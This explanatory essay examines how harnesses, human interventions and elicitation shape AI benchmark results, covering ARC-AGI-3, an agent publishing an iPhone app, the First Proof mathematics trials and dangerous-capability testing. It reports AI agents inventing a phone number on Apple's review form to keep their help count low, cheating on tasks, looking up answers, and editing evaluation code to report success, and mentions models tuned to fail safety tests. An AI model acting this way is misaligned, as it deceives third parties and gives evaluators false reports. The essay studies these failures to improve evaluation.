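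François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this argument. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He did not object to general settings that any developer can use, if the evaluator reports them and the cost. He also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness partly because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. Comparing models with the human testers doesn't settle whether this is fair, because the testers had no scratch pad but also didn't lose their train of thought after every click. If the benchmark is meant to measure only how well a model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, this loss is an incidental obstacle that the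 Provider Adapter removes, but if it is also meant to measure how well the model keeps notes, the Provider Adapter does part of the task for it.

A strict rule about harnesses also can't keep human knowledge of the benchmark out of the score, because a company can train a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of its test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number codes for colours in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned them.

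Opus 5 may be a similar case. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. The smaller gain is consistent with training on ARC-AGI-3-style puzzles but doesn't prove that it happened.

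Techniques that start in the harness can also become part of the model. ARC Prize points out that outsiders first prompted models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built this into o1. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into models too, and retained reasoning is arguably an example.

### Three questions to ask about a harness

An evaluator can tell the two kinds of help apart by asking whether the harness's builders knew the tasks, whether the harness helps on other tasks, and whether users get it.

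| Harness | Did its builders know the games? | Does it help elsewhere? | Do users get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of human moves | Yes | No | No |
| Duke's harness | Yes, three of them | In one of the two games reported | Not in a standard product |
| Provider Adapter for Astra | OpenAI says the settings don't target the benchmark | Probably, but no controlled comparison | Yes, in ChatGPT and Codex |

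The evaluator can test whether a harness contains knowledge of the tasks by freezing it and then running it on games its builders have never seen. Astra's 99.9% is reassuring here because it comes from the semi-private games. OpenAI still made some choice after the fact, since it turned on the two settings after studying Sol's failures on this benchmark, but the settings already existed and contain nothing about coloured grids.

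Testing whether a harness helps on unrelated tasks requires running those tasks with and without it. OpenAI mentions that Sol has beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, but that run used a different harness, and there was no comparison run with the features switched off.

What users get depends on which product they use and when. Codex applies compaction automatically, while a developer who connects to the model through OpenAI's older interface may not get the same features. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that keeps notes and lets the model search earlier parts of a long session, and it planned to make this the default within weeks. Anyone who claims that a test reflects realistic use therefore needs to specify the product and the date.

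Some harnesses are general and open to everyone, yet most users don't have them. Strands Agents, in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, claims that Opus 5 completed every level with Strands' open-source harness, and compares the result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%. This is the maker's claim about its own product. Outsiders can't run the semi-private games, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games. Even if the result is correct, it measures Opus 5 with that harness, so a customer who uses Claude without it shouldn't expect the same performance.

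### Comparing harnesses across nine benchmarks

ARC Prize began by using the same harness for every model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, standardised the system that hosts, records and prices each run, but let the harness around the model vary. They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Before this, only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same harness.

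A harness built for the benchmark outscored a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where they fix faults in real software. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. If the harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised harness would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. A score from a specialised harness will therefore often overstate what the same model achieves with general tools, though a programmer who uses that harness at work would be right to prefer the specialised score.

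Using one harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. An evaluator who used either harness for every model would have favoured one company without intending to. Shared software can also leave out a feature that only some models have. The researchers accessed the different companies' models through a common interface that at first didn't support GPT-5's reasoning, a problem similar to the one OpenAI complained about with ARC-AGI-3.

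The researchers also report that GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 on the website tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness changed, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found their most direct example of human knowledge affecting a score in τ-bench, the customer-service test described above. Its official repository included a harness that gave the agent worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used software to search the logs, and they excluded the results.

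Because a harness's effect depends on the model, a report is most informative when it includes each model's scores with a shared harness and with the harness its own users have. ARC Prize's post on Astra gives both scores only for Astra. Comparing Astra with Opus 5 as complete systems would also require a score for Opus 5 on the semi-private games with Anthropic's own context features switched on.

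## Human help during a long task: publishing an iPhone app

A harness gives a model the same kind of help in every run. When a task lasts for days, people may also step in to restart a program or answer a question, and the evaluator has to decide whether they did part of the agent's job. Kapoor and colleagues made that decision five times when they had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The experiment was the first in a series called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations).

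### The task and the instructions

The app could be very simple, because the team was more interested in the paperwork than the programming. To publish an app, a developer has to sign it with the right certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in questionnaires, submit the app for review and deal with any objections. The agent succeeded if the app ended up in the store.

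The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can use a browser and run for days. The team gave it a virtual Mac that it could control almost completely, an Apple developer account, a Gmail account for writing to Apple, and a GitHub account for storing its code and hosting the privacy policy. They also added a helper agent that checked the main agent's output and woke it every five minutes.

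The team told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed. It could freely hand over some jobs, such as solving CAPTCHAs. They feared that without this explanation the agent might not ask for help when it should, and they would underestimate its capabilities. They accept that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, but argue that this matters less when measuring capabilities, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. The agent could message the team at any time, and the team checked on it once a day in case it had stalled.

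Before the real attempt, the team did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple, and fixed several faults in the setup that these exposed. Preparing the computer and accounts took about eight hours of work and $50. Rehearsing was sensible, but it may have reduced the number of interventions in the real run, since the faults fixed beforehand might otherwise have required some. Someone trying this for the first time would probably have to step in more often.

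In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent began handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost $8,400. Nobody had told the agent to economise. If someone had, evaluators couldn't have told from the logs whether it could do so unprompted.

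The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

### Five interventions

Kapoor and colleagues list the interventions in an essay about the experiment:

- Apple blocks simulated mouse clicks on sensitive windows, such as the one that approves a login with two-factor authentication. A person had to deal with these.
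- The agent had to ask the team to log in to the Apple developer account.
- OpenClaw's background program crashed, and someone restarted it.
- The agent had to get the team's approval before publishing the app, to comply with Apple's policies.
- The agent couldn't find credentials that the team had already given it, and asked for help.

The team attributed the first four to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, and only the lost credentials to the agent. The approval hardly counts as help, because the app was ready and a person just agreed to release it.

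Whether Apple's block on simulated clicks is an incidental obstacle depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that an agent can work through the submission process, it doesn't matter that a person had to approve a login. But Kapoor and colleagues also warn that spammers may soon use agents to submit thousands of apps, and they alerted Apple four weeks before publishing their results. The block matters more for that warning because it stops software from acting without a person. It would barely slow down a spammer who could approve one login and then submit a hundred apps, but it would be a real nuisance if every app needed its own approval. Submitting a single app doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

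### The lost credentials

The agent was monitoring Apple's review when it lost track of the credentials. A team member suggested reusing the ones it already had and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its notes but didn't try to log in. Instead, it found a key, stored in the usual hidden folder, that let its software query the App Store directly, and it went back to monitoring.

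Kapoor and colleagues call this "not a capability gap but a memory-management issue". The agent recovered once someone prompted it, so it could evidently still access Apple's systems but had forgotten that it could.

That distinction works if the test is meant to measure getting access to Apple's systems. It is less convincing if the test is meant to measure whether an agent can handle a long process from start to finish, because that includes remembering where things are. Similarly, the model in the dinner example could plan a menu without nuts once someone reminded it.

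Unlike the dinner model, the agent noticed the problem and asked about it, so its success depended less on an attentive person. It didn't follow the suggestion it received, so perhaps any reply would have made it look again. The team could have tested this by restarting the agent from a saved copy and replying only "please continue". If the agent had still found the key, that would have shown that the content of the hint didn't matter.

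A later experiment by much of the same team gives a reason to treat memory as a capability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents spent six days on research projects and increasingly ignored instructions they had acknowledged earlier. The paper lists this among five main causes of failure and says that an agent on a multi-day project has to manage what it keeps in its context. By that standard, losing the credentials was a small example of a real weakness in the agent.

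### The crash

Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming infrastructure for the crash was a judgment call, and say that other evaluations of this kind rarely explain such decisions. The case for their choice is that the model didn't write OpenClaw, and that a program that has stopped can't restart itself. If the agent had caused the crash, for example by filling the disk, the blame would shift to the agent.

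The other difficulty is that a crash in the harness, though incidental to a claim about Claude Opus 4.6 alone, counts against a claim about Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, which is what a customer would run. Someone planning to leave this agent alone for ten days would want to know that it stopped once and a person had to restart it.

### The invented phone number

Apple's review form had a field for a phone number. The team hadn't supplied one, and the agent entered a made-up number of the kind reserved for fiction instead of asking them. Apple approved the app anyway. The team discovered the made-up number only when they went through the logs later.

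They suspect that their own instructions encouraged the agent to invent a phone number. An agent that expects to be marked down for avoidable questions has a reason to make something up instead. They had mentioned CAPTCHAs as an example of help that wouldn't count against it, but a phone number is a less obvious case. If they are right, the scoring rule encouraged the agent to deceive Apple, and the deception made the result look better, because asking for a number would have raised the count of interventions from five to six.

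One run can't confirm this explanation, because an agent might invent details on a form even without such a rule. Repeating the form-filling step several times with and without the rule would test the explanation. In the meantime, an evaluator can tell the agent that asking for facts only a person could know won't count against it, and can report invented facts alongside requests for help.

The episode also weakens the argument that it doesn't matter whether an agent knows about a capability test. The published app shows that the agent could publish one, but the team also measured how much help it needed. An agent that knows its requests for help are being counted can lower the count by not asking.

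### Recording the help

Kapoor and colleagues' rule is to help an agent with incidental obstacles. This works only if the evaluator records when, why and how they helped. The researchers acknowledge that without careful documentation, headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy.

The paper's abstract accurately mentions "only a single avoidable manual intervention", but a hurried reader may remember one intervention rather than five. Readers also won't learn about the eight hours of preparation until much later in the paper.

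Human help can make a much larger difference. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which two coding agents tried to train a small model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and produced solutions that cheated. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it. The statement "Claude Code trained a model to act as a computer" would be true but would omit the help that its success apparently depended on.

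The table below shows how an evaluator might record the lost credentials. The events are real, but the time and the wording of the reply are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 6, 14:10 |
| What the agent was doing | Checking the status of Apple's review |
| Problem | Could not find the developer account credentials we supplied during setup |
| Who raised it | The agent |
| Exact reply | "You already have credentials for this account. Try those and tell us when the two-factor prompt appears." |
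| What the agent did next | Searched its notes, found a stored key, resumed monitoring without logging in |
| Classification | Avoidable. We had already supplied the information |
| Without help | Unknown. Apple might have approved the app anyway, but the agent might not have found out |

The exact reply matters because a summary like "provided assistance with credentials" could describe either "try again" or "the key is in this folder", which are very different amounts of help. The last two rows contain opinions, so it's best to fill them in at the time, before anyone knows whether the run will succeed.

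Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can fill in part of such an entry. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* explains that a person can connect to a running agent, interrupt it and send it messages. Inspect logs interruptions and stores each message with "operator" as its source, so a reader can tell it apart from the original task. If the person ends a run early, Inspect logs that too, and the person chooses whether to score the run or treat it as an error. That choice affects the success rate, so it needs a stated reason, just as a hint does.

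An evaluator can also give the agent a tool for asking questions, which makes it easier to see who started an exchange. Inspect's guide describes no field for recording why a person stepped in, so the evaluator has to write that down separately. The evaluator also has to write down anything that happens outside the program, such as approving a login on a phone.

### Faults that lower scores and shortcuts that raise them

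People have good reason to help an agent when the test environment is faulty. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test, had led it to understate by nearly 50% how often agents solved a task in all of five attempts. Refusals can also lead a test to understate ability, because a model that declines a task or stops engaging with it gets the same zero as one that tried and couldn't do it.

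Shortcuts, by contrast, inflate scores. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the answers to security puzzles on blogs or opened the test's dataset on a public website. Some agents asked to fix software bugs looked up the corrected version in the project's history. Others, asked to reproduce a paper's results by running its code, read the results from a text file instead. Some changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

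An evaluator who steps in only when an agent gets stuck will correct the first kind of error but not the second. The evaluator will notice a stalled run, but an agent that has found the answers on a blog appears to be doing well. The evaluator therefore has to read the logs of successful runs as carefully as those of failed ones. The invented phone number came from a successful run, and counting interventions would not have revealed it.

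### How often users step in

Users also interrupt agents, so an evaluator who never helps may create less realistic conditions than one who helps as users do. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. They could pause the agent, take over and hand back control. The 400 recorded tasks make up a dataset called CowCorpus.

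On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On tasks people chose themselves, the agent took 6.1 and the person took 0.9. By these averages, people took about 16% of the steps. But the paper also reports totals of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, which would put the human share at 35%. The agent total roughly matches the averages, but the human total is nearly three times what they imply, so the true share is uncertain.

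People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or couldn't get past a CAPTCHA or an awkward menu. They also stepped in when the instructions were incomplete. For example, one person asked for toothpaste and remembered the brand only after seeing what the agent was about to buy. An evaluator who follows Kapoor and colleagues' rule would help with the CAPTCHA but not with the wrong click. The rule is therefore a way to find out what an agent can do rather than to imitate how people use it.

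Users also differed a lot, and Guo and colleagues sorted them into four groups. Some stepped in briefly and handed back control, some kept alternating with the agent, some took over late and finished the task themselves, and some never stepped in. A silent evaluator realistically represents only the last group. To estimate what users as a whole would achieve, an evaluator would need to know how common each group is, and would then be measuring the agent and the person together. The result should also include the person's time, which came to 24 of the 117 seconds on the set tasks.

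These figures probably don't apply to CRUX. They come from tasks that took a minute or two, and the participants had agreed to work alongside an agent, so they were presumably watching the screen. Few people would watch an agent wait ten days for Apple. A more realistic rule for such a task might be to check on the agent once a day and answer any questions, which is close to what Kapoor and colleagues did.

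Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, from the agent's progress, when a typical user would step in. Their best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, but a rule that always predicts "no intervention" has the same accuracy, because people leave most steps alone. Unlike that rule, the model caught some interventions. However, its F1 score for them was only 0.30 out of 1. This score combines the share of interventions it caught with the share of its predicted interventions that were right. An evaluator who used the model to decide when to help would often help at the wrong time.

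### Help that didn't rescue a research project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the team gave agents more generous help, and the agents still failed. The team took the main research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether changing a language model's internal weights could control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate. The researchers who wrote the two papers helped to draft the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

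The agents, this time Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had five days, a large budget and access to powerful computers. Besides setting up accounts and the like, the paper lists three interventions:

- OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions, so the team changed it to start a new session and direct the agent back to its files.
- When both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewing software had rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time, the team gave them another 24 hours.
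- The drafts were so hard to read that the team asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly.

Only the bug was an incidental obstacle. Managing time and writing clearly are both part of producing a research paper, so the extra day and the request to rewrite compensated for the agents' weaknesses at the task itself. The team allowed the extra day because they wanted to know the most the agents could do.

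The number of interventions is misleading here too. The repair counts as one, but the new software restarted one agent 14 times and the other five times, and the agent lost some of its working memory at each restart. The two papers were about equally poor, so the team doubts that the restarts mattered, but two runs on different questions are weak evidence.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personality traits got a 2 and the one on the detector got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers still complained about the writing after the rewrite. But they were impressed by the agents' reading of earlier research and ability to run large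 experiments, and each paper contained a minor finding of some interest.

The generous help does little to weaken the conclusion, because agents that failed with an extra day and editorial advice would probably have failed without them too. The help would be a bigger problem if the agents had succeeded, since they might have needed it to do so. The restarts are an exception because they may have held the agents back. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But when the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, they saw many of the same weaknesses.

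Because the team didn't fix each fault as soon as it appeared, it also got much more evidence that the agents could do the engineering. During the detector project, four rented computers kept crashing because a system folder was missing. The agent found the cause and repaired it, even though this looked like the kind of fault an evaluator would fix. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle the two agents couldn't resolve themselves.

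## Expert guidance in mathematics: First Proof

The people who helped the iPhone agent had to type a message or click a button, so their help could be recorded. An expert can also help a model without giving it a hint, for example by reading several attempted proofs and keeping the best. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried the same ten mathematics problems with different amounts of this kind of help.

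### Ten questions with unpublished answers

The problems came from First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians. They released ten questions from their own research on February 5 and the answers on February 13. They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, but kept the proofs off the internet so that no model could look them up. Most of the questions are lemmas, small steps towards larger theorems, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues explain in *First Proof* (2026).

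The organisers wanted to know whether AI systems could solve such questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". In their own trials, they gave each system one attempt and no follow-up messages, though they expected a conversation would produce better answers.

The project's website defined a solution as a proof that a model produces autonomously and that meets the standards of published mathematics. The model could not rely on people for "any mathematical idea or content", or for help finding the core of the problem. The organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible, but they didn't enforce any rules or grade the entries.

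*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out two cases that this definition leaves open. First, a reader might ask the model to clarify a technical point, as referees do with human authors. This adds no mathematical idea, but only an expert would know which point to ask about. Second, an expert might choose the best of many attempts. Feng and colleagues think that the rules allowed this but that it offers a potentially huge advantage unrelated to what the AI can do.

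### OpenAI's attempt

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it was still training and posted ten proof attempts just after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six were probably correct. OpenAI later withdrew the one for Problem 2, which left Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also puts the number of correct proofs at about five after expert review.

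OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision", which took several forms:

- People sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
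- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

The suggested retries are the clearest case of steering, because people judged which strategies deserved more time, even though the strategies may have come from the model. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes this as strictly against the project's rules. Requests for clarification are harder to classify, but a question about a particular step reveals where an expert has doubts, just as "Are you sure?" reveals an error if it is asked only after wrong answers.

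The model also changed during the week. It solved Problems 9 and 10 first, then at least three more as its training continued, so the five proofs don't measure any single version. OpenAI later published examples of prompts intended to simulate its manual interactions. These show what kind of help people gave, but without the full transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often they gave it or which proofs depended on it. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

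### Aletheia's attempt

Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. Feng and colleagues gave each question, word for word, to two versions of the agent, Aletheia A and Aletheia B, which used different underlying models. Gemini 3 Deep Think then followed a fixed prompt to check each proof, repair small faults and produce the final document. It rejected one proof of Problem 3 and revised two other proofs. The researchers never replied to the model, even when they didn't understand something it had written.

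Neither version produced a final solution to Problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. For the rest, the team consulted at least two academic mathematicians per problem, some of whom had ties to Google.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |

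"Correct" here means publishable after minor revisions. The two experts who disagreed about Problem 8 found no error but considered the proof too sketchy to be complete.

Aletheia A therefore solved four problems and Aletheia B five, while the reported result is six. The team states that there was "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions. But they then chose a preferred solution for each problem, and they admit that they used their own expertise to do so. Choosing at random between the two versions would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average. The team published the verdicts on both versions, so readers can separate the agents' work from the team's choice.

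OpenAI and Google together appear to have solved eight of the ten problems, compared with three for publicly available systems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests that the companies may have had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed human help. The February results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How a choice passes on expertise

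Problem 7 shows what choosing between two attempts can involve. The problem was to determine whether a certain kind of group can arise from a certain kind of closed shape. Aletheia A's answer relied on the Euler characteristic, which for simple shapes is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. The surface of a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so its Euler characteristic is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Sending every point to the opposite side of the cube pairs up the corners, the edges and the faces, so each count is even and the total is too.

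Aletheia A's proof assumed that the same reasoning applied to a much more complicated shape, without establishing the finiteness conditions that the reasoning needs. An expert familiar with this error can reject that proof and keep Aletheia B's without sending either system a message.

Spotting the flaw is hard for software too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used Aletheia A's proof to test an automated checker based on GPT-5.4. The researchers first removed a second argument that depended on the faulty one and added an assumption that specialists take for granted, because the extra argument or the missing assumption could have distracted the checker from the real error. These changes, which they disclosed, narrowed the checker's search. A mathematician choosing between the two original proofs would have had to narrow the search without help.

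One way to compare different kinds of help is to count the bits of information they supply. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among n options supplies at most

log₂ n

bits. The table applies this to an invented session in which a model makes eight attempts at a proof with 40 steps.

| What the expert does | Options | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a proof or asks for another | 2 | 1 bit |
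| Chooses which of eight attempts to continue | 8 | 3 bits |
| Says which of 40 steps looks wrong | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| Gives one of 1,000 possible reasons why it is wrong | 1,000 | 10 bits |

These are maximums because an answer the model could have predicted supplies less information. Small amounts also add up. An expert who reads up to eight successive drafts and stops at the first good one supplies up to three bits, the same as someone who picks from eight finished attempts. An expert who chooses one of eight directions on each of five days supplies up to 15 bits, enough to pick out one path among 32,768.

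The count doesn't measure how much the help improves the result. On Problem 7, a choice of at most one bit separated a critically flawed proof from a correct one. If a model proves a theorem in 20% of independent attempts, an expert who can always recognise a correct proof raises the success rate to 83% (1 − 0.8⁸) by choosing from eight attempts, whereas choosing at random leaves it at 20%. Unlike choosing the best of several prompts by their scores, this can find a proof that really is correct. But the expert has done the checking, which is often a large part of the work.

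### Later rounds

The organisers changed the rules for the second batch of ten problems, which they ran in May and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The main reason for the difference is that the organisers ran all the second-batch tests themselves. Each system had one attempt at the problems, with 24 hours and no further interaction. The organisers accepted only publicly available models, or harnesses built on them, which excluded unreleased models like the one OpenAI had used in February. They also published the code and logs.

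About 30 mathematicians graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions. It could contain an error if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. The grading therefore allowed for a little expert help after the run, but the referees applied the same rule to every system.

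Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, an academic harness that mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six passes for the harness at about $350 per problem, and four for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro at about $12. First Proof's later figures imply seven passes for the harness and five for the single query, probably because *ProofCouncil* leaves Problem 10 out of its comparison.

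Technical faults still complicated the results. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out. The single query's answer to that problem came from a separate retry.

In October, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems, again with no human input. They also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for a total of $1,888. Astra, queried once per problem, solved seven for a total of $36.

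This suggests that software can take over some of the checking and choosing that people did for OpenAI in February. If it does so without human help during the run, that work counts as part of the system's performance. But the two-problem gap doesn't show how much the checking contributed, because ProofCouncil also used several other models.

### Why guided results can still be useful

Mathematicians who use these systems at work will rarely send one question and accept the first answer. They will suggest another approach, question a step and discard bad drafts, so a test that forbids conversation may be less realistic for them than OpenAI's improvised week. The participants in February also did not have the official proofs, so their guidance was more like a researcher's than that of an examiner with an answer key.

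Problem 10 shows that guidance can be efficient. Two of Feng's co-authors solved it with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling several outputs and combining the best parts. Their solution matched the theoretical speed of the method Aletheia A found on its own, and took much less computing to find. Feng and colleagues report this solution separately and describe it as not strictly autonomous.

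Human help is no reason to dismiss such a result, but the result measures what those people and the model can do together. A graduate student with the same model might choose the wrong outputs, and the two experts might have solved the problem without the model. Estimating the model's contribution would require comparable experts to try similar problems with and without it. OpenAI's result is also a limited guide to everyday use, because few mathematicians can consult specialists in several fields within a week.

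*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a useful template for claims about AI in mathematics, with blanks for the tools, the expense, the level of human supervision, the kind of task, the success rate and the quality of the work. A claim with "none" for supervision describes an autonomous result, and one with "a specialist in the field, for six hours" describes a different but equally legitimate result. If the supervision is left blank, readers can't tell which kind of result is being claimed.

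### What to disclose

For the second batch's informal community trial, Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a complete transcript showing all human involvement and a record of the computing they used. The transcript should include failed attempts, because the successful attempt alone doesn't show how many others an expert rejected. It also needs a note on who chose between attempts, what they knew about the subject, how long they spent and why they stopped. If the model changed during the project, as OpenAI's did, each attempt needs a version label.

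For example, a disclosure for Problem 7 might read: "The model made eight attempts. A topologist spent six hours reading them, chose the fifth, and asked once why the Euler characteristic had to be even. The model then rewrote that step." A reader can see from this that the topologist's question pointed directly at the flaw, even though it didn't include a correction.

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given a model, so readers know the results cover roughly 9% of them. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI included the prompts for only ten. For the other 362, outsiders can check the proofs but not how much guidance the prompts contained.

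The team behind Aletheia has proposed a scale that grades human involvement and mathematical importance separately. A result can be primarily human, a collaboration between people and AI, or essentially autonomous. Importance runs from level 0 (negligible novelty) to level 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The team rates a paper that Aletheia produced on eigenweights, a topic in arithmetic geometry, as essentially autonomous and level 2, meaning publishable research.

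Separating the two grades makes it harder to present an easy autonomous result as a major discovery, or to call a major discovery autonomous when people heavily guided it. But three categories of human involvement are coarse. OpenAI's proofs in February could count as collaboration because people suggested strategies, or as essentially autonomous because the model wrote the arguments.

The team therefore also uses a "Human-AI Interaction card", a short chart showing who supplied each prompt and response. The card for First Proof lists the original question, Aletheia's response, the checking prompt and Gemini's response. It omits the team's choice between the two versions of Aletheia, so readers have to find that choice in the report's text.

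## Helping the model on purpose: tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could do something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. Governments and AI companies use the results to decide what precautions the model needs. Too little help during these tests can make a model appear safer than it is, whereas undisclosed help in the First Proof experiments could make a model appear more capable than it was.

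Suppose an agent fails all 50 tasks in a hacking test because its harness cuts off the second half of the instructions. The 0% score is accurate for those runs, but it isn't evidence that the agent lacks the skill. Fixing the bug is compatible with evaluator neutrality, which rules out hindering a model as well as helping it. Safety testers often go further. They may rewrite the prompt many times, add better tools or give the model more training, so that the test reflects what a determined person could get the model to do.

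Elicitation is the deliberate effort to bring out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it a command line, generating several responses and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. According to UK AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

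Under-elicitation means failing to discover some of what a model can do. A low score may then reflect too little effort by the evaluator rather than the model's limits, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### METR's rules for fixing failures

METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published example guidelines for elicitation. It wanted to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, rather than as its developer had left it. Someone might steal the model and adapt it, and the users of a popular model will try far more prompts than any evaluator can. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

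The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Failure | Example | If it appears on a test task |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left | Fix it |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
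| Trade-off: easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it exhausts its budget | Either fix it, or try to solve it beforehand on other tasks and leave any failures that remain |

An evaluator can fix a spurious failure by correcting the cause and rerunning the task, by patching the problem and letting the agent continue, or by counting the run as a success. The last option is very generous, since an evaluator who counts a refusal as a success assumes that the model would have completed every remaining step. That may suit a deliberately cautious estimate, but readers need to know how many successes were counted this way.

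METR counts a failure caused by a bad habit, such as giving up early, as spurious only if an attentive person could spot and correct it without expertise in the subject or special knowledge of the task. This limits how much knowledge the evaluator can pass on. A similar rule applies to missing facts: the evaluator can supply today's date because it is useful on any task, but a hint that helps with only one task would cover up a real failure.

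METR also classes forgetting the goal and struggling to use earlier information as real failures, which would include the iPhone agent's lost credentials.

### Why tuning needs separate tasks

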